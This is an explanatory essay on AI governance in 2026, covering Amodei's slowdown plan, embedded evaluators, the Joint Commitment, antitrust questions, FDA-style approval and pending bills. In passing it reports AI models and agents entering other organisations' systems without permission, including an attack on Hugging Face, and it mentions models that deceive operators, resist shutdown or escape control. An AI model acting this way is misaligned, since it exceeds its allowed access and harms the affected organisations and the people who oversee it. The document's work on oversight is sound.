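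Slowing down helps only if researchers can use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about systems that can. Current models do show such faults. He believes one or two more years of research on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

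His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei ranks the possible international agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*:

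1. Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Governments agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. Governments set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.
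4. Governments substantially limit the overall pace of AI development, or pause it.

He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips in the meantime. Neither government welcomed the plan. Alberto reports that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* newspaper called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Rival executives responded more warmly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that AI progress should be slower than it could be. He acknowledged that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs, but said that pacing would be well worth them. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call. He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For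 AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would not address Amodei's first worry, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits to AI capabilities, rather than to the pace of development, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Fauchet (2026) reports in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that Altman called this the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

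A speed limit that slowed every company by the same amount would let the leader keep its lead. Under Pachocki's plan, which sets the same ceiling for every company, the leader would have to wait at the ceiling while the others caught up, so it would give up the most. Both plans need a reliable way to measure what a model can do, and Pachocki's also needs a way to measure how well the model's developers understand it.

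Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026 to work on the broader questions that advanced AI raises, wants a permanent institution to oversee AI. According to Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, he and his team have been developing a body through which government and industry would set safety standards together. She objects that AI companies would have too much influence over how the body is run, financed and organised.

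### Embedded evaluators

None of these plans can work unless someone can check whether a company is keeping its commitments. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators from METR or a similar organisation in the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help judge how well its models are aligned.

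Evaluators working inside the company would also examine how it trains its models, not only the finished products. After months there, they are more likely to know how employees have already used a model than an outside tester who receives it shortly before its release.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could help restraint last by exposing cheating sooner, but only if they are free to report their findings outside the company. Developers will reasonably want to protect trade secrets, so much depends on what the terms of access let evaluators disclose.

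Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors act for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot end the arrangement just because it dislikes their findings. An evaluator who is there only at a company's invitation has no such protection. Ramos asks who would select the evaluators. In an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said that outside auditing would remain "company-controlled" until companies settle the measures and publish them.

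Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

### The Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment seems to have been largely Mark Zuckerberg's work. According to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026), the Meta chief executive had the idea after talking to Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reported that the two had discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then consulted Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch.

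Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two newsrooms reached the same conclusion.

Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and Amodei signed, as did Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. The document is also titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

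The text is about a page long. The table follows the wording quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Clause | What the companies promise | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back |
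| Internal team | To give a team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How independent the team is of the managers who decide on releases |
| Outside auditor | To work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended | What the auditor may see, and whether anyone publishes the findings |
| Board committee | To appoint an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes problems | What happens if the committee and the managers disagree |
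| Meetings | To meet regularly and establish standards and best practices | When the standards will be ready, and whether they will bind anyone |
| Future law | To carry out these steps whether or not a law requires them, while accepting that it "may make sense" to write them into law later | Whether the companies would support a particular bill |

The clause on internal controls is substantive. It covers training as well as deployment, so it applies before a model goes on sale. The wording on hacking addresses a problem the signatories had already encountered. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

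The accord's auditing clause is weaker than it looks, because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with lax controls could pass if they worked as designed. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a pass at one company may mean something quite different from a pass at another. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but its wording would also allow an auditor who visits once a year.

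None of the four layers of controls and audits commits a company to slow down or stop at any level of capability. The companies promised to supervise themselves better, which is less than Amodei or Pachocki had proposed. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also contains no penalties or timetable.

By December 2026 the clearest step toward the accord's goals was Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. Anthropic had promised this more than two weeks before the signing, so it is weak evidence that the accord changed anyone's behaviour. The accord has no deadlines, so no one can show that a signatory is late. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not name its members or explain how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

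The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). Londono calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg himself described the accord as a start.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering whether they had benefits. They judge many others, including most joint technical standards, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

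Some forms of cooperation on AI safety are much legally riskier than others. An agreement among developers to use the same test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon looks like a technical standard, but an agreement that none of them will release a more capable model before next summer looks more like a limit on output. Ramos asks whether the law might treat a joint slowdown as cartel behaviour.

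Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law does not let rivals justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who say that racing makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument. They could try to distinguish their case, for instance by pointing out that an AI disaster could harm people who never bought the product, but they might lose. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

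Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He has suggested that the government give frontier developers an antitrust waiver. Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment is not such a waiver. The Justice Department can decline to sue, but states and private customers can bring their own cases, so a dependable exemption requires a statute.

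Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, opposes a waiver. He argues that it would let a few powerful companies in one country set the standards and the speed limit for everyone else. This worry is stronger because the proposal came from one of the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slowdown. A uniform speed limit would help Anthropic stay ahead.

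Altman replies that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. That is true of anything a company will do alone, such as admitting evaluators, testing for longer or delaying its own model. But a company that will slow down only if its rivals also slow down needs some assurance that they will, and a direct agreement is the most obvious way to get it. The Joint Commitment avoids the most serious legal risk mainly because the companies did not agree to limit their output.

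### Checking promises and punishing breaches

Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, supports limits on AI but doubts that companies will keep to them without enforcement, because "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." He wants companies to agree on limits and ways to verify them, then take the agreement to governments around the world. Supporters of self-restraint can answer his objection only if outsiders can check the companies' promises and a company that breaks one loses more than it gains.

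Checking is the more advanced of the two. Evaluators embedded in a company could do it if they see training and internal use, keep their access when they find something embarrassing, and can report what they find to people outside the company. Anthropic has started embedding evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. The Joint Commitment requires much less and does not cover companies that have not signed it.

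The penalty for breaking a promise is harder to identify. Customers or recruits may leave, and other signatories may stop restraining themselves, though that would restart the race. Courts can punish some of the harm that AI systems do. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball. But such a case concerns the damage from an attack, and a company that skips promised tests may face no penalty if nothing goes wrong. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers.

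Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the incentives to race can reduce the risks. Amodei has moved some way towards that position. In November he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but its rivals are free to ignore them until Congress acts.

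## The view that AI models should need approval before release

In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on a podcast that AI companies should have to convince a federal regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. He said that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that a similar duty "seems like the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

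Hinton's billion-dollar figure is slightly above the best estimates for a typical drug. He left the details of an AI test to others. According to Financial Express, he doesn't want AI development to stop. He puts the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within a few decades at 10–20%, which he calls a personal estimate. He also guesses that there is only "a year or two before everything gets much worse". If he is right about that, an AI regulator that developed as slowly as the FDA would come too late, since Congress took more than half a century to build up the FDA's powers.

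### Four reasons to require approval

The evidence often doesn't settle whether a new model is safe, so whether it can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. Today a developer may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Under an approval system, the developer would first have to show that it is safe enough. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote *Safe before sale* (2023) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, explained the difference in an interview with Tech Policy Press. Developers had agreed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to their models, but the institute's staff had to find the risks, whereas Stein and Dunlop would make developers prove that their models are safe.

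An approval requirement also changes the race because it applies to every competitor. If a law stops both companies in the earlier two-company game from racing, each earns 7, as it would if both chose restraint, and neither has to trust the other or care much about future profits. The law also avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute have not agreed among themselves to limit output.

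However, the same requirement may not delay every developer equally. Developers would still compete to pass first and reach the market, as drug companies race to finish their trials, but some of that competition would shift from cutting tests short to completing them well. A rule about release would not slow what companies do with models internally, and an American rule might not apply to developers abroad.

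Another argument for requiring approval is that it would produce knowledge about AI models that companies have too little reason to produce themselves. A company that pays for a difficult safety test bears the whole cost, while its rivals can learn from the published method and its critics can use a bad result against it. Companies therefore test less than would be best for society. The AI Now Institute brought together experts on the FDA, the drug industry and AI to discuss what AI regulators could learn from the agency. Its memo describes the drug industry before the FDA as largely opaque. The FDA made companies investigate their drugs and submit the results, which helped create a field of expertise that doctors, researchers and patients could use.

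Finally, after some disasters, nobody can compensate the victims. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, applies this point to company law. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested. The article argues that this privilege is fair when insurance or compensation funds can pay for the harm a company does to others, but that no fund could pay for a catastrophe on the scale AI developers themselves describe.

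A company can lose no more than it is worth, which weakens its incentive to prevent larger disasters. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a company worth $2 trillion has an expected loss of only $2 billion. If it cares only about its own losses, it will not spend $3 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

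Only the burden of proof strictly requires an approval step. A law could make every developer run the same tests, publish the results and carry insurance without giving any official a veto. Supporters of approval could reply that companies would test less carefully if their sales did not depend on the results. AI Now calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage of regulation because companies then have the strongest reason to comply.

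### The disasters behind American drug law

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated or mislabelled medicines, but a company did not need permission to sell a new one. The government could act only once a drug was in commerce, and it had to prove a violation. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels covered false statements about a drug's ingredients but not false claims that it cured a disease. Congress banned such claims the following year, but only if the seller intended to defraud.

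In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S. E. Massengill company, made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a widely used drug for throat infections. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, the company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. Massengill shipped 633 crates of it, mainly for children with strep throat. About a month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and an American Medical Association laboratory found that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly chemical used as antifreeze.

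The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide, but the product killed more than 100 people. The 1906 Act did not make it illegal to sell an untested poison as a medicine, but the agency could seize the product because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. It required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, though not that it worked, before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

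In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already on sale in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a newly appointed medical officer at the FDA, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The application would take effect if she did nothing, so she repeatedly declared it incomplete, which restarted the review period. She asked about reports of nerve damage in patients, and later asked whether the drug was safe during pregnancy. In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

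Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. *Certified Safe* puts the number in the United States at 17. Some of their mothers had taken tablets that Richardson-Merrell had given to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials. Under the 1938 law, the FDA could refuse to let the company sell the drug, but it had little control over trials before that point.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first held up the application. She could stop the drug because the company had to prove it was safe, and her case is the best historical support for shifting the burden of proof. But the decisive evidence of harm came from countries where the drug was already on sale. If every government had been as cautious as the American one, scientists might have taken longer to discover the danger.

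The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug and more control over human trials, and ended the rule that allowed a drug to be sold if the agency did not act. The demand for proof of effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely because of high prices, and his bill was struggling until the news about thalidomide revived it.

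After 1962 the FDA also had to check whether older drugs worked. By 1984, with the help of expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences, it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them (about 30%) not effective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades. This supports the argument that companies will not produce some important knowledge unless a law requires it.

In both 1938 and 1962, a disaster helped pass a bill that was already under discussion. Congress had been considering a new drug law for four years when people began to die from the elixir. The laws it enacted therefore depended on what others had already drafted, which gives supporters of AI approval a reason to work out the details now.

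The history does not show that disasters reliably lead to good laws, because it leaves out the disasters after which Congress did nothing. The AI incidents of 2026 have so far led to a voluntary accord rather than a federal statute. Someone who shares Hinton's fears would also find little comfort in this history, because the country could learn from 100 deaths but could not learn from an extinction. A simple experiment on animals would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, but the history does not show that a regulator could have equally useful tests for AI.

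### Designs for approving AI

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed a federal agency for algorithms in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), years before the first chatbots based on large language models. The agency would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are. It could set standards for some and require disclosure from others, but nobody could sell or distribute certain complex and dangerous algorithms without its approval. To get it, a developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that there were satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. This test works better for the software in a self-driving car than for a frontier model, whose developer does not have to name an intended use.

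Stein and Dunlop wrote about foundation models, a term that covers frontier models and other general-purpose systems. They compare the riskiest of these to the FDA's Class III medical devices, which get the strictest review. In their scheme, the regulator would stay in contact with the developer from early development, could demand a wide range of information, and would review riskier and more novel models more closely. The developer would have to prove the model safe and effective before selling it, and could give researchers early access or test the model in a sandbox, a controlled setting that limits the harm it can do. After release, the developer and others would report harmful incidents.

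A central regulator would approve the foundation model, and sector regulators would approve products built on it. Stein does not think this would take as many staff as the FDA, which he says has 18,000. He cites an estimate by The Future Society, a research group, that the EU AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models would add less than 2% in compliance costs. But he says those rules are weaker than what he and Dunlop propose, so their scheme would probably cost more. He also concedes that the FDA's approach mainly catches risks that trials can reveal, and that a regulator that works closely with an industry may lose some independence.

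AI Now is more doubtful about requiring approval for the underlying model. In its memo, it finds the FDA's approach most useful for specific applications, because a regulator can then ask whether the product works and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm. For these models, AI Now suggests looking to how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system, and at a minimum requiring developers to document the model and its training data. It also warns against the FDA's funding arrangement, in which drug companies pay fees towards the agency's reviews and have some influence over its budget.

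Whether it is better to approve models or applications depends on the harm. A regulator checking whether a program that screens job applicants is biased would do best to test that program. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a task for OpenAI and were not part of another company's product, so a regulator that approved only applications would have had no reason to examine them.

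*Certified Safe* takes most of its design from aviation instead of medicine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before it enters service. The equivalent process for AI would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a large threshold of computing power:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a "Training Authorization". It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will develop, and lets the regulator verify its safety and security measures.
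2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator writes a list of requirements for deployment. The developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer and the regulator carry out and verify the experiments and check the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "model deployment card" that sets out how the developer may deploy it, with instructions for keeping it safe and secure afterwards.

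Because the process starts before training, the regulator could also guard against the theft of a model's weights. *Certified Safe* argues that approval also suits frontier AI because developers already follow similar stages, and because training is so expensive that a regulator would have only a few models to examine.

The proposal's main evidence is the safety of American airlines, which had seen only two deaths since 2010 while flying more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people. The record also leaves out the 346 people who died in 2018 and 2019 on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft flown by foreign airlines. The FAA had certified the MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing. Flying is still very safe, but the MAX crashes show what can happen when a regulator relies too heavily on the company it is supposed to check.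 An AI regulator with few experts of its own would be tempted to do the same.

*Certified Safe* admits that the scheme isn't ready to use. Tests are not yet reliable enough, nobody has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee safety, and a threshold based on computing power may become a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A developer might also secretly use an uncertified model inside the company. *Certified Safe* therefore urges governments and researchers to work first on better evaluations, clear conditions for deployment and ways to track computing power.

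### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution.

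The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Its teams would try to defeat a model's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those expected from real attackers. They would also look for signs that the model deceives its operators, resists shutdown or could help an enemy make weapons. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over the model's code, weights and training data. A developer that refused could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

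The programme would not meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval, because nobody in it could stop a developer that cooperated from releasing its model, even if the department's report was alarming. The government would also do the testing, so the developer would not have to prove anything. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements, and later suggest options such as nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

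Supporters see the bill as a useful beginning. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill a foundation for effective governance despite a few small flaws. The bill would produce some of the knowledge that an approval agency would need.

The minimum fine of $1 million, however, is only about half of one per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue, which averaged about $184 million in the third quarter. The bill sets no maximum, and a court might impose much more. But a developer that expected to pay only the minimum could profit by ignoring the law.

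The bill has made little progress. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. It says her support might help the bill get a hearing, but that industry opposition is likely. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

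### Bills that would require permission

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and those able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". It would also halt development of other advanced systems until a new federal body had set rules and begun reviewing models.

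After that, companies would need one permission to develop an advanced model and another to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would inspect models before release and could order a company to modify a dangerous one or disconnect it from the internet. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation and assets, and people who recklessly violated it could go to prison for up to 20 years. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology develops, and would have complete access to companies' premises and computer systems.

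The bill would avoid two weaknesses of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because officials could refuse permission and the penalties might deter even a very rich company. But its definition of superintelligence may be too broad. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, a 2026 survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the definition's criteria. Developers say that today's models already do this, so the definition's breadth would depend on how officials combined that criterion with the others.

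The table compares these proposals. The AI Now entry summarises the institute's lessons from the FDA, which do not amount to a complete scheme.

| Proposal | Trigger | Gates | Evidence demanded | Who tests | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt | Certain complex and dangerous algorithms | Before sale or distribution | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use, and measures against misuse | The developer supplies the proof | A new federal agency | Exclusion from the market |
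| Stein and Dunlop | Foundation models, with stricter review of riskier and newer ones | Before the model goes on sale, then again for some products built on it | Safety and effectiveness | The developer, with early access for researchers | A central regulator for models and sector regulators for products | Exclusion from the market |
| AI Now | Mainly the sale of an AI application | Before sale | Benefits that outweigh harms | The company | Not specified | Exclusion from the market, and penalties far above present levels |
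| *Certified Safe* | Planned training above a threshold of computing power | Before training and before deployment | An experiment for every requirement on an agreed list | The developer, with checks by the regulator | The regulator | Loss of legal permission to train or deploy |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Before release outside the company | Participation and requested information, but no proof of safety | The Department of Energy, with outside assessors where feasible | Nobody rules on safety | At least $1 million a day |
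| Sanders-Casar bill | Advanced models, as the new department defines them | Before development and before deployment | Compliance with the department's safety rules | The department inspects models | The Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison, loss of authorisation and forfeiture of assets |

The most important difference is whether a developer needs permission before training. An opinion article in the Observer uses the drug analogy to argue that developers should be free to experiment in the laboratory and face strict checks only before release. But a drug company needs the FDA's permission before its first human trial, years before it can sell the drug. A rule that covers only release would also let a developer use a dangerous model internally, including to help build the next one. A check before release may be enough if the main worry is what customers might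 do with a model, but someone who fears losing control of the model itself has good reason to want an earlier check.

The *Observer* article points out that China already requires security assessments for certain generative AI services. This shows that a government can check AI services before release. But the Chinese authorities put much of their emphasis on controlling content and preserving social stability, so their example provides little evidence about whether such checks would prevent a catastrophe.

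The *Common Dreams* article instead proposes that Congress require a federal licence before a frontier developer sells shares to the public. The licence would require an independent evaluation before deployment, compensation funds, and a power to halt training that contracts for computing capacity could not override. Anthropic completed its share offering in November without such a licence. Representative Ro Khanna, who cosponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans another bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government has put safeguards in place, according to Crowell & Moring.

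### Powers to block a model

Some politicians want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model without requiring approval for every model. In September 2026, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating such a bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. A company could appeal to a federal court. Stan relies on a Reuters report with unnamed sources, and the senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

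Anthropic offered lawmakers a more limited version in October. Its draft bill would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then go to court, but no other agency could suspend a model.

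AFP notes that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Anthropic therefore has its own reasons for wanting a judge to approve any future suspension.

Under both proposals, a model could go on sale unless the government acted in time. Officials would have to find the danger and, under Anthropic's draft, prove to a judge that it was imminent. They would be in nearly the same position as the FDA before 1938, except that they could step in before release. They could most easily block a model whose tests showed clear signs of danger, but Kelsey could not have met such a standard when she first held up thalidomide.

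Requiring full approval before release had little support in Congress at the end of 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) listed the leading ideas as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency, and did not include approval before release. It reported no consensus on which ideas would become law.

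Democrats won both houses in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require in the Senate. President Trump, who has resisted anything that might hold back the industry, could then veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

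## The view that an approval agency would do more harm than good

In May 2026, a senior White House official proposed on television that AI models be treated like drugs, the closest the US government has come to doing so. Within a month, President Trump had signed an order with wording that ruled out interpreting it as drug-style regulation. Critics of an approval agency had argued for years that it would delay useful technology, protect the largest companies and give officials power over speech.

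### From Hassett's proposal to the order of 2 June

The proposal followed Anthropic's April announcement of a model called Mythos. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order on such models. He said companies would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*.

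The White House soon distanced itself from the idea. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, said the president would keep empowering innovators, "not bureaucracy". David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential council on science and technology. He said Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

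The administration invited AI executives to the signing of an order on 21 May and called it off that day. Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, and that the order "could have been a blocker". In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had each spoken to the president since the previous evening.

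The draft, however, contained nothing like Hassett's proposal. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before launch, and it already included a clause stating that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory anyway.

Trump signed a similar order on 2 June that cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). He told people who feared an "FDA for AI" that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, as the conservative site NewsBusters reported in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

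### What the order asks and rules out

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet this definition.

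The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

Sacks overstated what the order forbids. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials therefore can't use that section to demand a licence, but they keep any powers other laws give them. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute anyway.

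The order also laid some of the groundwork for a compulsory system, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes. It created a threshold, a test and a way for developers to hand over their models. Congress would have to add a duty to take part and a power to refuse.

### How the government has acted since

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The controls led to the nearly three-week suspension that later made Anthropic want a judge to approve any such order.

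The next company was OpenAI, which showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before their launch on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, after 12 days of restricted access, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

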